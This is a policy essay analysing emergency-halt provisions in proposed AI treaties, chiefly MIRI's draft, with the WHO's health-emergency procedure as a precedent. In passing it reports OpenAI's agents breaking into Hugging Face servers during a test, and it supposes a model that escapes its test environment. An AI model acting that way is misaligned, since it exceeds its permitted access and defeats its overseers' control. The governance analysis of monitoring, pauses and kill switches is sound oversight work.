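Opponents can easily block confirmation by staying away. If six members are absent, the council has no quorum and cannot vote, so the change lapses after thirty days. The five permanent members would need only one ally to do this.

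The 24-hour deadline has no clear starting point. If it runs from the director-general's signature, the council must vote by the next day, but if it runs from the opening of a meeting, the council could wait until the fourth week. It is also unclear whether rejecting the change early, say on day two, ends it at once or only ensures that it expires on day thirty.

In MIRI's draft, a change lasts beyond thirty days only if both countries agree to it. In both drafts, the old rule returns unless the change is approved.

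### Whether a veto applies within the thirty days

More importantly, MIRI's text is unclear about whether one country can cancel an emergency change before the thirty days are up.

One clause gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions and lists no exceptions. Read literally, the clause would let Washington or Beijing cancel a change within minutes, and the change would last only as long as both accepted it. The notes to Article III support this reading. They describe the technical body's ability to decide quickly as an advantage but add that its decisions must survive a possible veto by any council member.

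The emergency clause suggests the opposite, because it provides that changes "remain in effect for thirty days" and mentions the veto only for the period after that. Lawyers often let a specific clause prevail over a general one, which would favour the director-general. MIRI's May 2026 summary doesn't settle the matter, because it describes emergency updates that last "up to thirty days" and, separately, a veto over the technical body's decisions.

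Even without a veto, either country would have some influence over the director-general, who serves a four-year term, renewable once. Under MIRI's draft, the council decides by consensus, so neither government could dismiss her alone, but either could deny her a second term. The two governments would also supply the agency's regular budget. Under the book's draft, all member states would contribute to the budget, and appointing or recalling her would require two thirds of the council, so she would be better protected from any one government.

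### The order to pause a training run

The power closest to an emergency halt is in Article IV and is separate from the thirty-day power. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause in a run or a class of runs until it considers them safe to continue.

The order needs no vote and has no expiry date. A change to a threshold lapses after thirty days unless the council supports it, but a pause could last for years. Neither draft defines "worrisome" or gives the company a hearing. Article IV of the book's draft gives the power to the agency as a whole, so it is unclear whether the director-general could sign the order herself or would need the council. MIRI's draft gives the power to the technical body, which she heads.

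The drafts differ more in how a run begins. In the book's draft, a state reports the run, which may go ahead if the agency has not answered after thirty days. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice, and the state can appeal against excessive delay. An overworked secretariat that neither answered nor gave notice in time would therefore approve the run by accident.

MIRI's draft reverses this default. Inspectors representing the United States and China must be at the training facility, and both must approve in writing before the run starts. Either can refuse or demand modifications. The inspectors also check that the code uses only methods from an approved list. The rule applies in every member state, so a French laboratory would need approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors. This seems safer, because a refusal comes before there is a run to interrupt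 and before any emergency has begun. But it lets either government hold up a rival's harmless project without giving a reason.

The pause order covers training but not models already in use. Scher said in his talk that a treaty could ban training and leave other uses alone as long as nobody had yet trained a dangerous model, which he believed was true in August 2025. Once somebody had, he added, the line between banned and permitted uses would have to move. Eleven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the assumption that nobody has trained a dangerous model now looks doubtful.

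The agency would have only a less precise way to stop a dangerous model already in operation. Article VII requires owners to power off AI hardware if the agency decides it cannot verify that the chips are free of prohibited work. The agency could stretch this clause to shut down a cluster during an emergency, although its stated purpose is to enforce limits on activities such as large-scale training.

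### Inspections, disputes and the use of force

If the danger is at an undeclared site, the agency must first gain access through a challenge inspection, a procedure both drafts borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention. After the council approves an inspection, the state must grant access within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave. A state would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

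The 24 hours start only when the call for an inspection goes out. The council has no deadline for deciding, and the inspected state must also approve the team. The agency would keep lists of acceptable inspectors, which should shorten disputes over who is on the team. Under MIRI's draft an inspection needs consensus, so neither the United States nor China could be forced to admit a challenge team. Each could still use its own intelligence services, and the draft encourages this by giving both countries everything the technical body learns.

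The dispute procedure in Article XI is slower. A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty notifies that state, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply. If the complaining state is not satisfied, it can ask the council for help, but the council has no deadline here either. The council can eventually demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend force.

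The drafters hope this is quick enough to make states wait for a ruling, but Article XII lets them act without anyone's permission. Any member state may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that somebody is building superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The state should normally try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first, but it may skip these steps when time is short. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and other members promise not to retaliate.

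The council reviews the attack afterwards. In the book's draft, a majority could condemn an attack by the United States or China, but in MIRI's draft the attacker could apparently block the condemnation with its own vote.

The drafters base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, which a training run is not. A government outside the treaty would therefore have good grounds to reject the argument, though members would have accepted it by joining, at least on paper.

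### A pause that the United States opposes

Suppose an American company is training a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the permitted maximum. Both inspectors have signed. The run would take about six days on 1,000 H100s, if the drafters' estimate for 16 chips scales up. At noon on the third day, the technical body tests a saved copy of the model, finds that it can break into well-defended servers, and orders a pause. The US government objects that models already on sale can do the same, and that the delay would only help China.

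Under the book's draft, the United States has one vote in fifteen and no veto. It could ask the council, which oversees the secretariat, to have the order lifted, but the draft has no procedure for this. If it let the run continue anyway, a majority could find it in violation and call for sanctions. Nobody could force it to comply, but it would be openly defying a decision it had no right to block.

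The emergency power in MIRI's draft depends largely on whether the United States can veto a pause. The general veto clause suggests that it can, since a pause order is a decision by the technical body. But the same article lets the technical body exempt certain safe projects from the limits, "subject to the Executive Council's veto power", and the pause clause has no such phrase. The technical body could argue that the drafters left the phrase out on purpose, and the United States could reply that the general veto applies without it.

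If the veto holds, the run continues and China needs another way to stop it. China's inspector has already approved the run, and the text contains no right to withdraw approval. A challenge inspection and a finding of violation both need American consent. The director-general could cut the worldwide cap below the size of this run, but the United States might veto that too.

China could still open a dispute. If it does so at noon on day three, the run will finish on day six, before the American explanation is due at noon on day eight.

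China's remaining option would be Protective Actions, for which it would have to show credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. If the American veto was valid, the run broke no rule and an attack on the data centre would be unlawful even under Article XII. If the veto was invalid, the United States was defying a lawful order, and China would have at least part of a case. The lawfulness of an attack on American soil could therefore depend on ambiguous wording in the veto rules.

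The drafters left out a technical fix that they mention in their notes on withdrawal from the treaty. Kill switches inside large clusters would let each country permanently disable the other's chips. China could then stop the run without a missile strike, but it could also disable American data centres during an unrelated dispute. The council would control the remote shutdown that MIRI's Article VII envisages once the technology exists, so that shutdown too appears to need American agreement.

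### Why MIRI preferred a two-country council

Scher and colleagues argue that power over the agreement should reflect where leading AI development happens. Most of it happens in the United States and China, so no treaty can work without both. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They also expect a smaller group to adapt the agreement faster, and they leave room for the council to add members later.

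MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that a defensive military alliance between former rivals facing an urgent common threat is a better historical model for the agreement than nuclear non-proliferation, the usual comparison. Such allies do not normally let a council of other states outvote them on matters of survival. MIRI also argues that a coalition could deter and detect projects by countries that refuse to join if it controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing.

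The argument from power is convincing. The book's draft looks fairer and would always produce a decision if enough members attended, but neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to sign a treaty under which six elected members could confirm restrictions on it. The argument from speed is weaker. Two governments can act faster than fifteen when they agree, but a unanimity rule may never settle a disagreement that a majority vote would settle after a day.

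The United States and China are most likely to disagree when an order targets one of them. Most large training runs take place in those two countries, so most emergencies probably would too, and the government with the most to lose from a halt could then veto much of the procedure. The two-country council would work better against a third country's project, but the agency needs its own emergency powers least in that case, because the two countries could put heavy pressure on the third anyway.

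Other governments have the further complaint that MIRI's draft has no assembly of all member states. The United States and China could amend the treaty alone, and every other member would have to accept the change or begin a twelve-month withdrawal and lose its large chip clusters. In the book's draft, an amendment fails if any member state rejects it, which protects small countries but would make the treaty very hard to update.

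Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors, impose losses on industry and markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They consider these drawbacks preferable to a race to superintelligence. Readers who think the danger is smaller will weigh them differently and may also doubt the whole approach. Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argue that traditional arms control is poorly suited to advanced AI, and propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Their criticism of arms control would apply to either council.

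The gap over the veto would be easier to close than the political one. One sentence added to the treaty text could suspend the veto for the first thirty days of any emergency change or pause. Each government would then risk at most a month's delay to one of its own projects, and would be assured that its rival could not block an emergency measure during that month. Either government might refuse even this, but negotiators would at least find out before an emergency.

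## Emergency provisions in other proposals for an AI treaty or agency

The thirty-day powers in MIRI's treaty and its predecessor are unusual. Most other proposals for an AI treaty or agency contain limits, licences or inspections, but no procedure for an urgent halt.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft ban on AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) asked for an agency that would approve large training runs in advance. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broad treaty to which states would add detailed agreements, called protocols, one at a time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the earlier proposals and adds a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty relies on AI safety institutes, the public bodies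 that several governments have set up to test advanced models.

None of the four sets a voting rule for a halt. On the other main questions they differ.

| Proposal | Who could stop a run | On what finding | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Each state, within its own borders | The development is dangerous, for example because a run is about to cross the limit | Not stated |
| PauseAI | An international agency, by withholding approval | Nobody can guarantee the system's safety | Until somebody can |
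| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Probably a council of states | The risk to global public safety is unacceptable | Until safeguards bring the risk down to a tolerable level |
| Scholefield and colleagues | The safety institutes, with states enforcing the pause | The model poses an unacceptable risk | Not stated |

### National emergency plans

Article IV of Miotti's treaty comes closest to an emergency procedure. Each state must prepare plans to detect and halt dangerous development quickly, for instance by stopping a training run just before or just after it crosses the limit, or by withdrawing customers' access to a model. It must also test these plans regularly. The tests may be the most useful part. If OpenAI had run one, it might have known beforehand how long it would take to find every version of its model in July 2026.

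At the chip speed the MIRI drafters estimate, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the limit in just over a day, so the time available could be short.

But each state would decide for itself whether to use its plan. If American officials thought a run in California was safe, Article IV would give no other government a way to stop it. Article VIII creates a hotline between national leaders, which a worried government could use to call Washington. Article II also provides for reporting suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council, where the United States could veto any binding order.

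The Security Council discussed the dangers of AI in September 2026. In a commentary for IPS Journal, a former OECD chief of staff wrote that many members wanted the Council to stay out of the way of other UN agencies working on AI, and cited the adage that when everyone is in charge, no one is.

Article VI of Miotti's proposal commits states only to negotiate a permanent agency in good faith. Until the agency exists, states would review the computing limit at a conference in Geneva at least once a year. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who think such limits need revision as often as every couple of months. Even that would be too slow if somebody published a training method that needed much less computing power the week after a conference.

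### Independent regulators and the problem of China

In 2024 Miotti and three co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, a longer plan that begins with a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful AI. In this first phase, national regulators with some independence from politicians would have the power to halt work. They could shut down a training run or a whole project, permanently revoke a developer's licence and, in extreme cases, dissolve the company and auction its assets. These powers are much stronger than a duty to hold drills, but a halt in two countries would still need two regulators to act.

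Critics doubt that such a regulator could exist in China, where agencies answer to the Communist Party. In 2020 the Chinese securities regulator blocked the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute. The company's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticized financial regulation, which alarmed the central authorities. So a Chinese regulator can stop a very large company quickly, but perhaps only when the leadership wants it to.

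Local officials are another weakness. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling air-quality monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A city that owed its investment and prestige to an AI laboratory might protect the laboratory in the same way. A more realistic aim than independence may be the arrangement in Chinese civil nuclear power, where regulators work within Party-led ministries but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the facilities alongside them.

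The United States shares this problem with China. The Commerce Department issued the US order on Fable 5, and the president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will.

### Approval before a run starts

PauseAI's plan has less need for an emergency power because large training runs could not start until the agency approved them. The group suggests one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as a possible cut-off. Developers could train a model more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety.

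PauseAI's plan calls for oversight during training but has no rule for what happens if the overseers see something alarming halfway through a run. They would presumably withdraw the approval, though the text gives no one the power to do so. MIRI's draft has a separate pause order for this situation.

The plan also doesn't explain whether the agency, which would have to approve deployments, could order companies to withdraw models released before it existed. By 2026 companies had released many systems more powerful than GPT-4.

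### Scientists who assess and a council that decides

In a proposal for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems that pose a negligible risk to global safety would need no common rules, and those that pose a manageable risk would need a licence. Only an international laboratory could develop systems whose risk was merely tolerable. Nobody could develop systems that pose an unacceptable risk until adequate safeguards existed.

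A council of states would set the boundaries between the tiers and decide on enforcement. A scientific commission would estimate how dangerous each type of system is and update those estimates. An agency would monitor compliance and recommend enforcement measures.

This system could allow an emergency halt if the commission moved a licensed model into the top tier, since the ban might then apply at once. However, Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe the commission as an adviser, which suggests that the council would first have to accept the new rating, and they set no deadline for the council to do so.

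The paper's rule on uncertainty would help in the first hours. When scientists disagree, regulators should consider a reasonable range of estimates and act on the most cautious ones. Suppose the council required the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe to be below 1 in 10,000, the standard the paper quotes for severe core damage at nuclear plants. If one group of experts put the yearly risk from a new model at 1 in a million and another put it at 1 in 5,000, the model would fail the standard even if nearly all the experts were in the first group. This makes a halt easy to justify, but it gives great influence to whoever decides which estimates are reasonable, and the paper leaves that open.

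### A pause on the word of the safety institutes

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty gives technical bodies the largest role. Institutes would evaluate every model above a computing threshold at intervals during its development, and they should be convinced that it poses no unacceptable risk. If they determine that a model does pose such a risk, states should ensure that its development pauses.

These two tests can give different results when the evidence is unclear, as it probably would be at the start of most emergencies. Suppose an evaluation shows that a model sometimes breaks out of its test environment, but the institute can't tell how much damage the model could do outside. The first test points towards a pause because the institute is not convinced that the model is safe, but the second does not yet require one because the institute has not determined that the risk is unacceptable.

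Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Luca Righetti favours tests whose results would clearly justify a pause to policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create bioweapons with an AI's help. Nobody could run such a trial during an emergency. Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to show that their systems are safe, which would let an institute order a pause immediately. But they accept that developers cannot yet fully explain how a system reaches its conclusions, and the UK's institute has stated that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A developer might therefore be unable to get the pause lifted.

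The proposal also leaves unclear which institute would decide, because it gives authority to an international network but has no rule for disagreements among its members. The most thorough tests require security clearance and deep access to the model, so an institute may be able to carry them out only in its own country, and the other institutes would have to accept its results. The decision on an American model would then rest largely with a US government body. China had no official institute when the paper appeared, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

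The states would keep final responsibility for enforcing a pause. An institute's finding would carry great weight, but the order to pause would still have to come from the company's own government.

### The proposals of 2026

The proposals made after the Hugging Face attack are less demanding than the earlier drafts. The September declaration, published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, does not set the thresholds at which states would meet or assign anyone to determine that a model has crossed one. It also gives those states no voting rule and no power to halt AI work. Governments would have to negotiate the details later, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

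The declaration also calls for mandatory testing before deployment. This would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which involved a model still in testing. Shared reporting of serious incidents, which the declaration also proposes, might have helped OpenAI to recognise its own agents' work sooner.

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Finnish President Alexander Stubb would also prefer such a body within the UN, but he is open to other forms so that nobody rejects the idea merely because the UN is involved, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Støre hoped that the G7 and G20 would also take up the subject because they are more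 focused. A small group would be easier to convene in an emergency, but China is not in the G7.

The commentary in IPS Journal argues that the declaration should have included an emergency mechanism and mandatory registries of risks. It points out that governments can create institutions quickly when they want to, as they did with the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. But it doesn't specify who would operate the emergency mechanism or how they would decide.

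On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter. They asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays Reuters. They also asked developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. This would prevent some emergencies, since an agent without a connection can much less easily reach another company's servers. The reported demands do not include a power to stop a run.

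A few days earlier Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI. The Hugging Face case suggests that it is not, because the Commission's power of recall did not cover that case.

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons agency, argued that the world has governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Robinson went further in a radio interview in November, saying "Pause it definitely," according to The Journal's *Mary Robinson says AI has 'gone far enough'*. In the reported remarks, she did not say who should order the pause or who could lift it.

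### The US-China channel and the UN scientific panel

On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. As far as public reports show, a warning sent through the channel would not oblige either government to stop anything.

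A direct channel could still save time. In the dispute described earlier over an American training run, the run could have finished before China received a formal explanation. Through a direct channel, China could get an answer the same day if the United States chose to give one.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a different purpose. Guterres called it a source of evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Bengio and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa chair the panel, which released its first thematic brief on 21 September. Guterres also encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, which suggests that it depends partly on what they choose to share.

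Unlike the EU's scientific panel, the UN panel has no regulator to alert. If its members concluded that a company had lost control of a model, they could publish the finding but could not trigger a halt.

### Technical bodies or governments

These proposals differ mainly on whether technical experts or governments should decide on a halt. Scholefield and colleagues would let safety institutes make the crucial finding, while Cass-Beggs and colleagues would leave the decision to a council of states advised by scientists.

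Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand," as quoted in IPS Journal. This is one reason to prefer the experts, though he may not have meant it as one. Diplomats who receive a technical file at short notice may be unable to judge it.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues reply persuasively that because everyone bears a global risk, a legitimate and representative process should decide how much of it to accept. A scientist can estimate that a model has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but her training gives her no special authority to decide whether the medical advances the model might bring are worth that risk.

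The two positions are easier to reconcile if governments agree in advance how much risk is too much and technical staff only apply that standard. This works if a test can show whether a model exceeds the agreed level of risk. Evaluations are not yet that reliable, and Scholefield and colleagues note that changes to the wording of a test can significantly alter a model's results. A technical official who applies a vague standard to unclear evidence is making a partly political decision. That is a reason to have her decisions expire quickly, as the two thirty-day drafts do.

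The commentary in IPS Journal cites a different compromise, from the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. A technical body assesses each country, and approval requires consensus minus one, so the country under assessment cannot block the result alone. In a council of 15, an order would need 14 votes, so the United States and one ally could defeat an order against an American company. In MIRI's council of two, one vote would be enough, so either government could halt the other's projects. The rule seems better suited to reports on bribery than to an urgent order against a major power.

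Governments would also have to decide whom to send. According to the commentary, the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, succeeded because its members have roughly the same job at home. AI has no equivalent group of officials, since few countries have an AI ministry and the existing ones cannot investigate or punish companies. An emergency council might therefore bring together a diplomat, a trade official and an intelligence officer, each of whom would need permission from a different department before voting.

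## The WHO Director-General's power to declare a health emergency

The WHO already lets a technical official decide in an emergency. Since 2007, its Director-General has had the power to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The Director-General consults a committee of experts but does not have to follow its advice, and member states do not vote on the decision. Two Directors-General have used the power nine times in total. Under the same rules, the declaration came a week after the first official report in one outbreak and almost a year after it in another. The rules grew out of an earlier emergency in which the WHO acted before it had the legal power to do so.

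### Travel advice without a legal basis

In November 2002 a new kind of pneumonia, later called SARS, began to spread in southern China. The Chinese authorities told the WHO about it only in February 2003. The International Health Regulations of the time did not require them to report it, because they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, was then Director-General. Her staff issued a global alert on 12 March. On 2 April they advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong province, and three weeks later they added Toronto. The regulations gave her no power to issue such advice, and it was unclear whether the WHO's constitution did. Canadian officials protested that Toronto was safe, and the WHO withdrew its advice about the city within a week. Although the advice was not binding, Toronto's hotels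 lost guests.

By July the outbreak was over, with fewer than 800 deaths. Although Brundtland had exceeded her powers, member states endorsed what the WHO had done and sped up work on new regulations. They adopted these in 2005, and the regulations took effect in June 2007. The regulations gave the Director-General an explicit power to declare a health emergency, but also required him or her to consult the affected country and a committee of experts, and put a time limit on the Director-General's advice.

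So states were willing to legalise an improvised emergency power once it appeared to have worked. They might have reacted differently if Brundtland had tried to close Toronto's airport.

### From a local report to a declaration

The procedure begins in the country where the outbreak occurs. A flow chart in Annex 2 of the regulations helps its officials decide whether to notify the WHO. They must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox and new types of human influenza. For other events they answer four questions:

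1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. The WHO can also pick up reports from doctors, journalists or other governments and ask the country to confirm them. The country then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

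If the Director-General thinks that the event is an international emergency, he consults the affected government. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) describes the two routes that Article 12 then provides. If the government agrees with him, he asks the Emergency Committee what he should recommend to states. If he and the government have not agreed within 48 hours, he follows Article 49, which requires the committee to give its opinion on whether there is an emergency. He then makes the decision himself, so the government can delay a declaration but not block it.

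Article 48 governs the committee. The Director-General chooses its members, mostly from a standing roster of experts, and at least one should be an expert nominated by the affected state. Members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The affected state may present its case to them but may not ask for a postponement to do so, which removes one way of stalling. The committee has no voting rule because its opinion is only advice.

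The Director-General makes the final decision. He must find that the event is extraordinary, that it endangers other countries through international spread, and that it may require a coordinated response. He must consider evidence including the affected state's information, the Annex 2 questions and the committee's advice. He has no deadline, and no emergency is declared unless he acts. The WHO's Executive Board does not confirm the declaration, and no court hears appeals against it.

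### Recommendations that bind nobody

After a declaration, the Director-General can issue temporary recommendations, for example that the affected country should screen departing passengers. Article 1 defines these as "non-binding advice". They expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. Each renewal can last up to three months, but the recommendations may not continue beyond the second annual meeting of the World Health Assembly after the declaration. The declaration itself has no expiry date.

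In practice, the outer limit has had little effect. The WHO declared the spread of polio an emergency in May 2014 and was still renewing its recommendations eleven years later. The three-month limit does at least require the Director-General to consult the committee regularly. The second mpox emergency ended after such reviews. Star's *DSÖ'den kritik M Çiçeği kararı*, a Turkish news report, says that the committee had reviewed the outbreak every three months before it advised ending the emergency.

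The recommendations are not binding, because states chose to keep control of their borders and hospitals, but some related duties are. Under Article 43, a government may go further than the WHO recommends, but its measures need a scientific basis and must not restrict travel more than necessary. If the measures interfere significantly with traffic, the government must explain them to the WHO and report them within 48 hours. The WHO can ask the government to reconsider but cannot penalize it for refusing.

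A declaration can still have large effects where others have prepared to act on it. Völkerrechtsblog cites research on COVID-19 showing that governments routinely invoked PHEIC declarations in their decrees, and that courts considered them when judging whether restrictions were lawful. The Ebola declaration of May 2026 started the countdown for the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of an emergency, according to *Day Zero* (2026), a statement by the mission's secretariat, IPPS.

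### Delays from a week to almost a year

The table covers six of the nine declarations. It measures each delay from the first official notice, which always came some time after the first infections.

| Outbreak | First notice | Declaration | Delay | What the committee advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 days | In favour, at its first meeting |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days | In favour, at its first meeting |
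| Ebola, DR Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 days | Against three times, then in favour |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days | Split, then in favour a week later |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 days | Against in June, no consensus in July |
| Ebola, DR Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 days | In favour, two days after the declaration |

The fastest declaration, for H1N1 influenza, brought accusations of overreaction. In June 2009 the WHO also declared H1N1 a pandemic under a separate scale of alert levels, which triggered several governments' contracts to buy vaccines. Most patients had only a mild illness. In 2010 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger, and the medical journal BMJ reported that drug companies had paid some of the experts behind the WHO's influenza guidance. The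 WHO had kept its committee members' names secret, which made suspicion easier, though it said the secrecy would protect them from outside influence.

An independent review in 2011 found no evidence that commercial interests had driven the decisions, but it criticised the secrecy. The WHO now publishes the names. The charge of overreaction looks weaker today. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but a 2012 study estimated that about 280,000 people died in the first year, with a very wide range of uncertainty.

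The next influential failure was declaring an emergency too late. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, called the West African Ebola outbreak unprecedented in March 2014 and said in June that it was out of control. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press show that WHO officials worried in June that a declaration would anger the affected countries, harm their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. By the time Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an emergency in August, more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000, according to *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?* An independent panel later called the delay unjustifiable.

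When the committee met for the third time, in June 2019, Ebola had just crossed from the Democratic Republic of the Congo into Uganda. The committee again advised against declaring an emergency. Its acting chair explained that a declaration offered little benefit and might do considerable harm, since neighbours could close their borders. That may have been a sensible judgement, but usefulness is not part of the legal definition of an emergency. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who had succeeded Chan, followed the committee's advice each time. The emergency was declared 350 days after the outbreak was announced in August 2018, but vaccination had begun within about a week of the announcement.

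For COVID-19, the committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split roughly in half. Some members thought there was still too little evidence of spread outside China. Tedros declared an emergency only after the committee met again a week later and supported one. During that week, the WHO's count of confirmed cases rose from 581 to 7,818. The independent panel that reviewed the pandemic concluded in 2021 that he could have declared an emergency after the first meeting. But it also found that many governments did little in February, after the declaration, so the week's delay was probably not the most damaging one.

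Tedros overruled his advisers for the first time in July 2022, when nine committee members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it. The opponents pointed out that the disease was spreading almost entirely among men who have sex with men and that few patients had died. Tedros declared an emergency anyway, arguing that the outbreak had spread quickly through new routes that scientists did not yet understand well. If the committee had been an executive council with a binding vote, it would have blocked the declaration.

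### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

In 2026 Tedros went further and declared an emergency before the committee had met. *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak and Cross-Border Response* gives most of the dates. On 5 May the WHO received reports of unexplained deaths in Ituri, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. A national laboratory tested 13 blood samples on 14 May, and the next day eight of them came back positive for Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola virus. Both affected countries declared outbreaks that day. Tedros announced the international emergency early on Sunday 17 May.

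WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) sets out Tedros's reasons for declaring an emergency. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had only eight confirmed cases and Uganda two, but there were also 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. So many of the first samples were positive that the outbreak was probably much larger than reported. The virus had already crossed a border, and no approved vaccine or treatment existed. Tedros acknowledged that he did not know how many people were infected or how far the disease had spread, and treated this uncertainty as a reason to act.

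The Director-General's statement originally listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the capital, but a second test was negative and the WHO corrected the text the same day. The decision did not depend on that case. Because the statement listed the evidence point by point, readers could see what was left after the correction. The American letter on Fable 5 gave Anthropic no details that it could check in this way.

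Tedros explained at a briefing on 20 May that he had consulted both health ministers and that action was urgently needed (WHO website, 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. Its chair was a professor from South Africa, which was not affected. The recommendations he issued on 22 May also ask every country to report each quarter on how it is carrying them out (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026).

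He had consulted both governments and publicly thanked them for their frankness. This suggests that they agreed with him, which would have let him use the quicker of the two routes in Article 12. If either had objected, he might have had to wait up to 48 hours and then hear from the committee before deciding. The fastest declaration procedure the WHO has used therefore probably requires governments to cooperate.

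The formal steps took less than two days after the laboratory result. Most of the twelve-day delay came earlier, while health workers were trying to find out what was killing people. Aid cuts may have lengthened the delay. The United States had cancelled about four fifths of its aid agency's global health awards, and thousands of community health workers who would have noticed unusual illness lost their jobs, according to Völkerrechtsblog. Similarly, OpenAI's responders to the July attack on Hugging Face failed for weeks to recognise what their own alerts meant. A quicker vote would not have helped in either case.

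The early alarm did not contain the epidemic. By 17 November the Democratic Republic of the Congo had recorded 11,613 confirmed cases, 5,678 of them fatal, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Uganda did much better. It postponed a religious festival that can attract two million people, and by the committee's second meeting, in August, it had found no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). But Uganda started with far fewer infections and was not fighting the disease in a war zone, so the comparison can't show how much the declaration helped.

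The renewals came late. The first recommendations dated from 22 May and should have lapsed on 22 August, but the WHO issued the next set on 24 August. That set should have lapsed on 24 November, and Tedros announced the revised version on 25 November, according to RTTNews' *WHO Updates Guidelines To Control Ebola Outbreak In DR Congo* (2026). Unless the WHO extended the old recommendations in the meantime, none were in force for a day or two each time. This hardly matters for health advice, since passenger screening doesn't stop when a document expires, but a company under a halt order could lawfully restart its training run during the gap.

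### A second level of alarm and the American rejection

For most of the power's history, the Director-General could only declare an international emergency or not declare one, and the same label had to cover outbreaks as different as polio, mpox and COVID-19. The panel that investigated the 2014 delay suggested an intermediate level, so that the WHO could warn the world earlier without declaring a full emergency. States later discussed an early alert while negotiating amendments to the regulations.

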